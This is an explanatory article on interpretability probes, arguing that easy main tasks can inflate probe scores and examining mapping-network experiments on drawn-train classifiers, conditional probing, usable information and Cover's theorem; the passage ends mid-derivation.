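# How easy tasks inflate the scores of interpretability probes

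## What a probe is and what a high score is taken to show

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right answer on most examples. The numbers the units produce for a given input are called the network's activations. They come without labels, so someone looking at a list of several thousand activations cannot tell which of them, if any, relate to wheels, grammar or the mood of a film review.

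Probing is a common way to describe a network's activations in human terms. A researcher takes a network that has already learned some task (the main network and the main task) and picks a concept, meaning a property of the input that people have a word for. The researcher then trains a small second classifier, the probe, to predict the concept from the main network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the researcher usually concludes something about the main network, for instance that it has learned the concept. How well the score supports that conclusion depends partly on how hard the main task was.

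Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language processing, dates the earliest studies of this kind to about 2015. These studies trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same idea for studying the layers of a network one by one. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite link activations to a formal ontology (a vocabulary of concepts with logical axioms that relate them) and call the probe a mapping network.

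### The procedure

Let x be an input, f the main network up to a chosen layer, and h = f(x) the activations at that layer. The concept c is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it doesn't.

1. Freeze the main network, so that nothing done later can alter its weights.
2. Collect inputs and label each one for c. The main network need never have seen these labels.
3. Run each x through the network and store h.
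4. Train the probe g on part of the stored data, so that g(h) comes as close as possible to c.
5. Measure how well g(h) predicts c on inputs that played no part in training the probe.

In Belinkov's example, the main network classifies the sentiment of a text, and the probe predicts each word's part of speech from the network's representations. In his formal account, the probe's score depends on the probe, the data used to train it, the main network, and the data used to train that network. Researchers tend to report the score as if it were a property of the main network alone.

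*LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, describes the typical setup for large language models, in which researchers place one probe after every layer and compare the scores. The concept being probed can be as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code, in which case the probe predicts a number or a range instead of a yes or no.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and predicts that the concept is present if the sum is above zero. Geometrically, this is a flat boundary meant to separate positive cases from negative ones. A deeper probe adds layers between the activations and the prediction, so its boundary can be curved. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose two designs by hand, a single neuron and a stack of three layers with 10, 5 and 1 neurons. They hold that linear combinations of activations are in general insufficient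 for extracting human-defined concepts, even though their single-neuron probe is linear.

Instead of designing a probe by hand, researchers can use architecture search, which *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) defines as automating the design of neural architectures for a given task. The paper reports that this method already beats the best human designs on many tasks. *Towards Explaining Actions of Learning Agents* (Rodrigues, Knorr and colleagues, 2023) applies it to probes. It describes creating mapping networks as a potential bottleneck for the whole approach and proposes automated search as the solution.

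### How researchers measure success

A probe's accuracy on its own training data means very little. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations and the researcher has 800 labelled pictures. A linear probe then has 1,001 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any labelling of the pictures, including one made by tossing a coin. The figure that matters is therefore held-out accuracy, the share of unseen inputs the probe gets right. For probes, this is also called extraction accuracy.

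Even held-out accuracy has to be compared with something. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 85% of the inputs lack the concept, a rule that always answers "no" scores 85, less than three points below the probe. The score from always guessing the more common answer is called the base rate. Many researchers balance their data so that half the inputs have the concept, which fixes the base rate at 50%. Some also compare the probe with an upper bound, such as human performance or a separate model that learns to predict the concept c directly from the input x.

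A second common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen input that has the concept than to a randomly chosen input that lacks it, with ties counting as half.

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Suppose three positive examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in seven of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "yes" and "no", or on how common the concept is.

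### What people conclude from a high score

On the weakest reading, a high score means only that h contains information about c and that a classifier of this kind can recover it. Researchers often draw stronger conclusions. Belinkov finds that they take good performance as a sign of the "quality" of the activations, or of how "readable" or "extractable" the information is, frequently without defining these words. Sometimes they also take it as a sign of how the main network does its task. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite conclude that their method lets people "peek into the concepts that a neural network has learned". They are more careful about the explanations they build from those concepts, which they describe as plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its output, not necessarily how it did.

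*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions. A probe's score can test at most the first condition, because the probe reads the activations without changing them.

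The stronger readings of a high score rest on an expectation about why networks should have concepts. In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, d'Aquin (2023) states that a network will learn relevant abstractions as a side effect of solving a problem "in sufficiently complex tasks". The condition matters because a network with a hard problem may have to break it into parts, and some of those parts may match human concepts. An easy problem creates much less pressure to do this, yet the probe's score may be just as high.

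### Three sources of a high score

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each picture contains one square or circle, either red or blue, on a grey background. The shape's size and position vary, and the four combinations of shape and colour are equally common. The main network's task is to detect red squares, which it does almost perfectly. A researcher probes one of its layers for the concept "red" and gets a held-out accuracy of 98%, against a base rate of 50%.

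One possible explanation for a high score is that the network has organised its activations around the concept. For example, training may have produced one group of units that responds to colour and another that responds to shape, with a later layer that combines them. If so, the probe has found something that training put there, and the usual interpretation of the score is right.

A probe can detect the concept without any such organisation. For example, subtracting each pixel's blue value from its red value and adding up the results over the whole picture gives a positive total for red shapes and a negative total for blue ones. This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could compute it from the raw pixels, without the main network. A probe can do the same on any layer that roughly preserves the picture's colours, and a layer with random weights might well preserve them.

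A probe can also get information about colour from the main network's answer. If the network outputs "yes" for "red square", the picture contains something red. A probe that receives only this answer and predicts "red" whenever it is "yes" is right on the quarter of pictures that show red squares. On the remaining three quarters, it predicts "not red" and is right two times out of three. Its accuracy is 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75%, even though its only input is a single bit that does not encode colour separately. If the data consist only of red squares and blue circles, the same probe scores 100%.

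In that last case, "red" and "square" also apply to exactly the same pictures, so no score can show which of the two a probe detects. Freiesleben gives the example of a dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A probe trained to find basketballs there may have learned to detect orange instead.

Near the output, a probe can always make use of the model's answer. Like a linear probe, the last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum, so the earlier layers have to arrange the activations so that a flat boundary can separate the answers. Alain and Bengio observed that linear separability rises steadily with depth, and they attributed this entirely to the last layer having to separate the answers linearly.

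**The probe has learned the concept itself.** Suppose the researcher probes for "square" instead, at an early layer that still holds most of the information in the picture. No weighted sum of pixels separates squares from circles when size and position vary. But a probe with several layers and plenty of labelled pictures can learn to detect corners, much as it would from the picture itself. The main network has then contributed little more than a copy of the input. Control tasks, which train the probe on randomly assigned labels, are one way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own.

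These sources can mix, and a score of 98% does not come with a breakdown.

### The easy-task argument

The argument against reading too much into such scores has three premises.

1. Researchers treat a high extraction accuracy as evidence that the main network has organised its activations around the concept.
2. A result is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the result would be less likely if the hypothesis were false.
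3. When the main task is simple, the concepts that bear on it tend to be easy to read from the input or to infer from the answer, so almost any probe will score well whether or not the network has organised itself around them.

When the main task is simple, high extraction accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network has any special structure for the concept. The score may be high because the task is simple, a possibility called the easy-task confound.

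Bayes' rule puts a size on "little". The odds in favour of special structure after seeing a high score are the odds beforehand multiplied by

$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{structure})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{no structure})}.$$

Take someone who starts at even odds. If a high score has a probability of 0.99 with the structure and 0.95 without it, the score moves that person from 50% to 51%. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as might hold for a hard task, a concept that is difficult to read from the input and a small probe, it moves the same person to 90%. (These figures are made up. Nobody reports the lower probability as a matter of course, and estimating it is most of the work.)

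The argument depends most on the third premise, which is an empirical claim. A defender of the usual reading can dispute it in two ways. First, the main task may be harder than it looks. A network's 99% accuracy shows that training succeeded, but the task may still have no simple rule. Second, the concept may be easier to extract from the trained activations than from the input or the answer alone, in which case something in the network must account for the difference. Supporting either reply requires a comparison that a single score cannot provide.

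The argument is only that the probe's 98% score doesn't show that the red-square network contains a tidy detector for red. The network may still contain one. The score also still supports the weakest reading, that the concept can be recovered from the activations, which is enough for someone who only wants a detector for red that takes little compute.

The difficulty of the main task affects how to judge a probe's design. If the task is easy, a single hand-made neuron may already score close to the maximum. An architecture search that reaches the same score has found a good probe, but its result does not show that the search was necessary.

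### Easy tasks, easy concepts and powerful probes

People can easily run together three explanations for a misleading score, and each calls for a different test.

A concept can be easy to detect even when the network's main task is hard. For example, a network might name bird species from photographs while a probe is trained to detect "the picture is mostly blue", which a sum over pixels can determine. Applying the same probe to an untrained network of the same design, or to the raw pixels, shows whether the concept is this easy. If the score hardly changes, training the main network contributed little to it.

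That test can fail to expose an easy main task. Suppose a network only has to separate squares from circles, and a researcher probes it for "has corners". A linear probe on the pixels does badly, and one on an untrained network may well do badly too. A probe on the last layer of the trained network does about as well as the network does at its own task, because in these pictures every square has corners and no circle does. The network has certainly learned to tell the shapes apart, but the probe's score is no evidence that it also represents corners. To find out whether the task is responsible for the score, a researcher has to train the same design on a more demanding task, keep the concept and the probe the same, and see how the score changes.

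A powerful probe is a separate problem, and the standard remedy is to use a weaker one. Belinkov quotes earlier work according to which complex probes may infer features "not actually used by the network", while linear probes are thought to reveal the features that the network does use. A linear probe limits how much the probe can work out by itself, but it doesn't stop an easy main task from inflating the score, since a single neuron is enough to infer "has corners" from the answer.

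## Mapping networks tested on classifiers of drawn trains

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested their mapping networks on classifiers of simple train drawings. A written rule determines the correct label of every drawing, so anyone can check how simple each main task is and how each probed concept relates to it. This makes the experiments well suited to examining the easy-task argument.

### The drawings and the three main tasks

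*Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) describes XTRAINS, the collection of 500,000 images that the drawings come from. Each image is 152 pixels square and shows one train over a random fragment of a photograph. A program picks the number of wagons, then each wagon's length, walls, roof, wheels and contents, using fixed probabilities. For instance, a wagon is 34 pixels long with probability 1/3 and 24 pixels long otherwise. The program also tilts the train by up to 30 degrees, thickens some of the lines and leaves out up to 10% of the train's pixels.

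Every image has 39 yes-or-no labels. The generator provides some, and a reasoning program derives the rest from an ontology. For example, a "long train" has at least two long wagons or at least three wagons of any length. A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, and a wagon with other shapes inside is a freight wagon.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used three main tasks, each of which is to recognise one type of train.

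- Type A covers war trains, which have a passenger car and a reinforced wagon (one with double walls), and empty trains, which carry nothing.
- Type B covers passenger trains, which have two passenger cars or a long one, and long freight trains, which are long trains with at least two freight wagons.
- Type C covers mixed trains, which have a passenger car, a freight wagon and an empty wagon, and rural trains, which have an empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagon.

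They trained a separate convolutional network (a design that scans an image with small learned filters) for each type of train. Each network learned from 25,000 images, half of which showed its type, and then classified about 99% of 10,000 new images correctly. Their training did not use the other labels or the ontology.

### From activations to a justification

The method starts with ordinary probing and adds a logical explanation of the main network's answer.

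1. Train a separate mapping network for each concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 800 labelled images for training, 200 for choosing between probes and 1,000 for testing. As input they began with all the activations that enter or leave the main network's final, fully connected layers, about 10,500 numbers per image.
2. For a new image, turn each mapping network's output into a statement, such as "this is a long train" or "this is not a passenger train".
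3. Give the statements and the ontology to a reasoning program. It searches for a smallest set of statements and axioms from which the main network's answer follows. This set is the justification.

In one example, the type B network correctly recognises a train as type B. The mapping networks identify it as a long train and a freight train, but not as a passenger train. The justification is that a train that is both long and a freight train is a long freight train, and long freight trains are type B.

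They produced justifications for 1,000 images per main network. All the justifications for an image were correct in 85.5% of cases for type A, 94.2% for type B and 90.6% for type C. A justification counted as correct if it used only concepts that the mapping networks had identified correctly, so it could pass even if the main network reached its answer in some other way.

### Relevant and irrelevant concepts

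De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected that a mapping network would recover a concept more accurately if the concept was relevant to the main task. They define relevance formally. Concept C₁ is relevant to concept C₂ if there is some set of facts A about a train x such that

- A and the ontology do not entail C₂(x),
- A, the ontology and C₁(x) together do entail C₂(x), and
- C₁(x) is consistent with A and the ontology.

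For example, a train with a passenger car may or may not be type A. If it also has a reinforced wagon, it must be a war train and therefore type A, so "has a reinforced wagon" is relevant to type A.

All three main networks were probed for the same 11 concepts. Accuracy was typically highest for the concepts relevant to a network and lowest for the irrelevant ones. "Has a reinforced wagon" scored best on the type A network and "rural train" on the type C network, where each is relevant. "Has a wagon with an open roof" is irrelevant to all three types, and the mapping networks could not recover it from any main network.

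The open roof is a plain feature of the drawing, much like a double wall. If simple drawings were enough to give any concept a high score, the open roof should have scored well too, but it didn't. So the scores depend on what each main network learned to do, and the simplicity of the images can't fully explain them.

The simplicity of the task can still contribute to the mapping networks' accuracy, because the answer usually helps to predict the concepts that determine it. This may have happened with "long train", which is not relevant to type C but which a mapping network recovered from the type C network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest that the network learned the concept because most type C trains in the data are long. But a probe that received only the network's answer would also beat the base rate, by predicting "long" whenever the answer is "type C".

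"Has a long wagon" is an exception in the other direction, since it is relevant to type B but was harder to recover from that network. The paper's explanation is that the network doesn't need this concept once it has "long train" and "passenger train". That may be true, but a similar argument could explain a low score for almost any relevant concept, which makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

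### How few activations a probe needs

The mapping networks do not need all 10,500 activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote a search procedure, Input Reduce, that starts at the layer nearest the output. It repeatedly trains a mapping network on that layer's activations and discards the least useful 20%, keeping the best set it has found. It then adds the preceding layer and does the same, stopping when a new layer brings no improvement. The table shows the results for the four relevant concepts that scored highest on each main network.

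| Main task | Concept | Accuracy with all activations (%) | Accuracy after selection (%) | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | has a freight wagon | 93.67 | 92.63 | 453 |
| Type A | war train | 97.19 | 99.30 | 4 |
| Type A | empty train | 99.37 | 99.42 | 2 |
| Type A | has a reinforced wagon | 99.50 | 99.28 | 4 |
| Type B | has a freight wagon | 96.76 | 96.29 | 2,374 |
| Type B | passenger train | 94.85 | 94.33 | 1,107 |
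| Type B | long train | 96.70 | 97.01 | 534 |
| Type B | freight train | 95.23 | 94.93 | 1,247 |
| Type C | has a freight wagon | 94.59 | 95.00 | 519 |
| Type C | rural train | 98.20 | 99.16 | 7 |
| Type C | mixed train | 94.84 | 97.50 | 14 |
| Type C | has a long wagon | 98.13 | 98.14 | 12 |

The average reduction is about 95%, but the results fall into two groups. Six of the concepts need at most 14 activations, while the other six need hundreds or thousands. All four type B concepts are in the second group, even though the type B network does its own task as well as the other two networks do theirs.

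A very small set of activations looks like a dedicated detector, and in some cases it may be one. But the search begins next to the output, where a probe can use the main network's answer. That answer makes "empty train" and "war train" much easier to identify, since every train of either kind is type A.

"Has a reinforced wagon" is harder to explain in this way. An empty train is type A whether or not it has a reinforced (double-walled) wagon, and a train with a reinforced wagon and some freight is not type A if it has no passengers. A probe given only the answer could not tell which trains like these have a reinforced wagon, yet a probe given four activations was 99.28% accurate. This is probably the best evidence in the table that a network computed something close to a human concept on the way to its answer.

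### Comparison with classifiers trained on the images

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also compared the mapping networks with convolutional networks that learned the same 12 concepts directly from the images. They varied the number of labelled images up to about 1,000, and for each concept they chose the best of 22 convolutional designs. The mapping networks typically scored higher, especially when labels were scarce.

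This is a real saving for someone who already has the main network. A purpose-built image classifier with the same labels usually did worse, which is also evidence that the concepts are not trivial to read from the pixels. But the mapping networks used activations from a network already trained on 25,000 images with type labels, and that training alone could teach a network to find a train against a busy background. Their advantage might therefore reflect a general ability to process these drawings more than anything specific to the concept. The low scores for irrelevant concepts suggest that this general ability isn't enough, although the three main networks differed in architecture as well as task.

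To see which parts of the image the mapping networks respond to, they then slid a grey square across each image and recorded how the network's output changed with the square's position. For "has a passenger car", the output fell when the square covered the wagon with the circle. In a picture with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both. They made 1,200 of these maps and, judging by eye, could make sense of them for 94% of the images.

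These maps make it unlikely that the mapping networks rely on meaningless correlations. They give less evidence about whether the main network represents the concept separately from its answer. If the square hides a war train's only passenger car, the train no longer looks like type A, so a probe that followed the main network's answer would also change its output at that position. To find out whether the main network uses a concept, researchers have to change its activations directly, as later experiments on these networks do.

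### Learning the definitions from the network

A justification depends on an existing ontology. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) removed this requirement in *Looking Inside the Black-Box* by using the mapping networks' outputs to induce a definition of whatever the main network recognises. Fulde (2023) describes the experiments in detail in a seminar review of the same title.

The set-up was close to the earlier one, with three main networks at about 99% accuracy, 11 concepts, and 800 labelled images to train each mapping network. The mapping networks had no hidden layer, so they were linear probes. Ferreira and colleagues kept only the concepts that a mapping network predicted with at least 90% accuracy. They then gave 3,000 images to a program that looks for a short logical formula separating the images the main network accepts from those it rejects. The most common results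 over 20 repetitions were:

- Type A: war train, or empty train.
- Type B: freight train and long train, or passenger train and not empty train.
- Type C: mixed train, or rural train.

The definitions of types A and C are equivalent to those in the ontology. The definition of type B contains an unnecessary condition, since a train with passengers is never empty.

Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* that the induced definition, when applied to the mapping networks' outputs, agreed with the main network an average of 99.7% of the time for type A, 98.7% for type B and 99.3% for type C.

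These figures are less impressive than they look because the main networks are almost always right. If a network relied on a different cue and still classified 99% of images correctly, the ontology's definition, applied to correctly identified concepts, would also agree with that network on 99% of images. When accuracy is this high, high agreement shows that the definition is correct but gives little information about how the network works.

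When Ferreira and colleagues used only concepts about whole trains, the induced definitions matched the ontology exactly. With concepts about individual wagons, agreement for type A fell to 94.6%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points between repetitions. One of these definitions of type A requires a train to have a passenger car or no freight wagon, and also a reinforced wagon or no passenger car. For these drawings, this is equivalent to the original rule. The main task is therefore simple once the wagons have been identified, since three yes-or-no facts about a train determine the answer. With sets of five randomly chosen concepts, agreement dropped significantly.

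In another test, they varied the number of labelled images per mapping network from 50 to 1,200. The average accuracy of the mapping networks correlated strongly with the agreement between the definition and the main network (r = 0.82). Better concept labels should produce better definitions, but the 90% cut-off probably also strengthened the correlation, because mapping networks trained on few labels are more likely to fall below it, which leaves the program with fewer concepts.

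The most useful experiment for studying the effect of easy tasks used a different main task. Ferreira and colleagues added four traffic signals to each image, one in each corner, and trained 50 main networks to report whether any signal was on. They arranged the images so that a top signal was on exactly when a bottom signal was on. A network could therefore answer correctly using only the top pair or only the bottom pair, and no one could tell from its answers which pair it used.

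The definitions induced from the true labels were always the same and mentioned only the bottom signals. Those induced from the mapping networks' outputs varied, using only the top signals for 22% of the main networks and only the bottom ones for 42%. The kind of image and the concepts were the same throughout, so this variation suggests that the mapping networks detected real differences between the main networks. Some of it could be noise from training the mapping networks, and repeating the procedure several times on one main network would show how much.

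### Other kinds of images

Fulde's main criticism is that all of these results come from synthetic pictures. He argues that the relevant content of the train drawings varies in only a few, nearly discrete ways, so finding a representation that separates the classes is "rather trivial", and he takes the unrealistically high accuracies as a sign of this. The comparison with image classifiers suggests that learning this separation from pixels is not trivial with only a few hundred labels. But a main network trained on 25,000 images has already learned most of it, and his doubt about whether the scores would carry over to harder problems is still valid.

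Agafonov and Ponomarev extend the method to other images with *RevelioNN*, a software library that builds mapping networks for convolutional classifiers with a yes-or-no output. It can train a separate mapping network for every combination of layer and concept, which makes 110 networks for 10 layers and 11 concepts. It can also use a heuristic to skip some combinations, or train one larger mapping network that takes all the chosen layers as input and predicts every concept at once. The larger network removes the need to search for the right layer, but it is a more powerful probe, with several layers of its own.

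Agafonov and Ponomarev demonstrate the library on synthetic pictures of geometric shapes and on photographs of pizzas. The pizza network recognises the class "meat or vegetables", meaning pizzas with bacon or pepperoni, or with both tomatoes and onions. They applied the sliding-square test to a mapping network for pepperoni and found that it responded to the right parts of the photograph. They consider the results on real images good, but they support this with example pictures and give no accuracy figures to compare with those for the trains.

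Photographs partly answer Fulde's objection, since photographs of pizza are much messier than line drawings. But the rule behind the main task is still short, and the method depends on this. Agafonov and Ponomarev assume that the main network's class follows reliably from the concepts being probed. When this holds, the class will often carry information about the concepts too, so moving to realistic images does not remove the easy-task confound.

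### Automatic design and the ceiling on scores

Rodrigues and colleagues propose architecture search in place of hand design. They are interested in agents, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, whose decisions depend on neural networks. Mapping networks use the agent's activations only after its training is over, so the same approach works whether the agent learned from labelled examples or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

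Search could be worth having simply because it saves labour, but the train drawings are poorly suited to testing whether it also finds better probes than people do. The hand-designed mapping networks in the table above average 96.6% with all activations, and four of them exceed 98%, so even a perfect probe could improve on those four by less than two points.

Differences of this size are difficult to distinguish from chance. Suppose a hand-designed probe scores 98.0% on 1,000 images and a searched probe scores 98.8% on another 1,000. The searched probe has made 12 errors against 20, which sounds like a clear improvement. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two scores is

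$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.980 \times 0.020}{1000} + \frac{0.988 \times 0.012}{1000}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 percentage points. The observed difference is 0.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 0.3-point advantage for the hand-designed probe to a 1.9-point advantage for the searched one. Each test set would need about 1,900 images for the margin to shrink to 0.8 points, and about 3,900 for a true difference of that size to show up reliably (four times in five).

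Testing both probes on the same images can help, because only the images on which they disagree matter. If the searched probe's 12 errors are all among the other probe's 20, they disagree on eight images and the searched probe is right on all of them. Two equally good probes would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If the probes have no errors in common, the split is 20 to 12, which could easily happen by chance. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a researcher who publishes only the accuracies leaves out the information needed to judge whether the searched probe is better.

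De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite averaged their results over 20 repetitions with different samples, which reduces the margin in the example from 1.1 points to about 0.25 if the test sets are independent. By that standard, the improvement for "war train" in the table, from 97.19% to 99.30%, is real, while the change for "empty train", from 99.37% to 99.42%, could easily be chance.

Architecture search adds another problem, because it tries many designs and keeps the one with the best validation score. If 50 designs each have a true accuracy of 98%, any one of them has a 1.8% chance of making no errors on 200 validation images. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 gets a perfect score is about 59%. The search would then select a design that appears flawless but is no better than the rest. A fresh test set corrects the inflated score, but the choice of design is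 still arbitrary.

Probes would be much easier to compare if their scores were lower. If one probe scored 80% and another 90% on two sets of 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.1 points, so the second would be clearly better. Gaps that wide are only possible when the concept is so hard to recover that a simple hand-made probe fails on many images.

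## Why an easy task can make concepts easy to read

Suppose a main network has to answer "yes" when an input has property A, property B or both. A occurs in 30% of inputs and B in 5%, independently of each other. The network always answers correctly, and its last layer holds only that answer, as a 1 or a 0. A researcher who doesn't know this trains a probe on the layer to predict A.

The probe does best by predicting A whenever the answer is "yes". It is then right on the 30% of inputs that have A and on all the "no" inputs, which lack A and make up 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of inputs. It is wrong only on the 3.5% with B but not A. Its accuracy is therefore 96.5%, against a base rate of 70%, and its AUROC is 0.975, even though the layer contains no separate record of A.

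A probe for B gets a very different score from the same layer. Only 15% of the "yes" inputs have B, so the probe is most accurate when it always predicts "not B", which scores 95%, the base rate. A and B play identical roles in the rule, but A looks well represented and B looks absent only because A is more common.

The answer is less informative about A when something else often produces a "yes". If B has probability b, the answer-only probe scores 1 − 0.7b, as long as at least half of the "yes" inputs have A.

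| Probability of B (%) | Inputs answered "yes" (%) | "Yes" inputs that have A (%) | Best answer-only accuracy for A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 33.5 | 89.6 | 96.5 |
| 20 | 44.0 | 68.2 | 86.0 |
| 40 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 72.0 |
| 60 | 72.0 | 41.7 | 70.0 |

### Scoring the probe within each answer

A simple check is to split the test inputs by the network's answer and score the probe separately in each group. In the example with b = 5%, 10,000 inputs divide into 3,350 answered "yes" and 6,650 answered "no". The answer-only probe always predicts A in the "yes" group and is right 3,000 times, or 89.6%. In the "no" group it scores 100%. Always guessing the most common label in each group would give the same scores, so the probe's 26.5-point lead over the base rate disappears.

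If the activations hold more information about A than the answer gives, a probe can beat 89.6% in the "yes" group. Suppose a second probe scores 98% overall, slightly above the answer-only probe's 96.5%. If its 200 errors all fall in the "yes" group, it is right on 94.0% of that group and avoids 150 of the answer-only probe's 350 errors. AUROC within the group shows this improvement more clearly, because guessing scores 0.5 no matter how common the concept is.

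The inputs should be split by the network's answer, not the correct label, because the probe could be copying the network's answer. Even then, the probe can use some information about the answer. Most networks output a number and then turn it into "yes" or "no", and that number may be higher for inputs with both A and B than for inputs with only B. A second comparison, with a probe that receives only this number, tests for this. Splitting the inputs doesn't work if the concept never varies among inputs with the same answer, as with corners and squares.

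Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a more general method. They train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline joined to the activations, then subtract the first score from the second. They used a word's fixed embedding as the baseline, to measure what a language model's later layers add to it. The language model ELMo has two such layers. When they compared each layer's score with the baseline's, the first layer held 0.04 bits more about parts of speech than the second. With conditional probing the gap was 0.02 bits, so part of the apparent loss between layers was information that the embedding already had.

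The main network's answer can serve as the baseline in the same way. This is convenient for tasks with many possible answers, because one probe covers them all. But a linear probe that receives the answer as an extra input can only shift its threshold with the answer. Training a separate probe for each answer also lets the weights differ, but leaves fewer examples per probe.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, observed this kind of leak in trained networks. One of their main tasks was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was whether the sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never". They trained the main network only on examples without negation words, so it could not learn to use them. They then trained probes for negation on datasets where negation and contradiction were correlated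 to different degrees. When the two were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose as the correlation increased, although the main network's training had not changed.

To detect the problem, Kumar and colleagues look at the inputs on which the concept and the main label disagree. They divide the probe's accuracy on these inputs by that of a clean probe, which uses no main-task features, and report how far the ratio is from 1. In the A-or-B example, these inputs are the 350 with B but not A, and the answer-only probe gets all of them wrong. The measure is similar to within-answer scoring, but it requires a clean probe, which a researcher may not have.

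They also prove that a probe may use features of the main task to detect a concept even when the network represents the two separately. Suppose some activations perfectly separate examples with the concept from those without it, and others carry only features of the main task. A common kind of linear probe picks the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the main-task activations agree with the concept on those examples, giving them weight moves the boundary further away. The probe therefore uses them, even though they don't improve its accuracy on the training data.

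### The answer as a floor and the input as a ceiling

Information theory gives limits that hold for any network. The mutual information I(h; c) is the number of bits by which knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about the concept c. According to the data-processing inequality, computation cannot increase this quantity. The network computes h from the input x and its answer ŷ from h, so

$$I(\hat{y}; c) \le I(h; c) \le I(x; c).$$

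In the example, uncertainty about A starts at 0.88 bits, and learning the answer reduces it by 0.72 bits, to 0.16. If the input determines whether A is present and the network does the task perfectly, every layer the answer passes through must hold between 0.72 and 0.88 bits of information about A, or at least 82% of what is available.

Accuracy at the last layer has a similar lower bound. A linear probe can use the same flat boundary that the network uses to produce its answer, so the best linear probe for A will score at least 96.5%, whatever else training did to the layer. This is the most exact form of the easy-task argument's third premise. It requires only that the network does its task well and that the answer nearly determines the concept.

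If the activations never hold more information about a concept than the input does, it isn't obvious what a probe can reveal about the network. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues reply that measuring mutual information was never the goal of probing.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encrypted messages to show what mutual information leaves out. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the plain text is far more useful to any real reader.

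### Usable information

Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let g(c | h) be the probability that a probe g gives to the correct value of the concept. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any probe in the family can achieve:

$$H_V(c \mid h) = \inf_{g \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 g(c \mid h)\right].$$

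Usable information is the reduction in this penalty compared with the best probe that sees no input at all:

$$I_V(h \to c) = H_V(c) - H_V(c \mid h).$$

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, processing can increase it.

Suppose an input has two bits, u and v, with all four combinations equally common, and the concept is "exactly one bit is on". The input determines the concept completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of u and v, and the best one gives a probability of 50% for every input, so the usable information is zero. If we add a unit that is on only when both bits are on, a linear probe can compute u + v − 2 × (both on), which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and so extract the full bit.

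That extra unit could be the main network's answer. The task "Are both bits on?" is so easy that a single neuron can solve it from the raw input. If a layer contains the answer alongside a copy of the input, a linear probe can read "exactly one bit is on" perfectly. The same probe fails on the input alone and reaches only 75% accuracy on the answer alone. So a probe that beats both of these baselines may still not have found anything that training built for the concept. A stricter version of conditional probing would use the input and the answer together as the baseline, and in this case it would correctly show that the layer adds nothing to them.

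Usable information depends on which family of probes is chosen. A larger family can extract at least as much from any layer, but its probes also do more of the computation themselves, which is why researchers measure probe complexity. The definition also assumes the best probe in the family, but researchers have to train their probes on limited data and may not find it.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

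With few labelled examples, a probe can fit its training data by luck. The theorem describing how easily this happens is usually cited as Cover (1965), but Cover (1964) had already set it out in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, where he credited several previous proofs.

There are 2^p ways to label p points in N dimensions "yes" or "no". Cover's theorem counts the labellings for which a flat boundary through the origin can separate the "yes" points from the "no" points. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the count, C(p, N), by adding one point at a time.

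1. Start with a separable labelling of p points and add another point.
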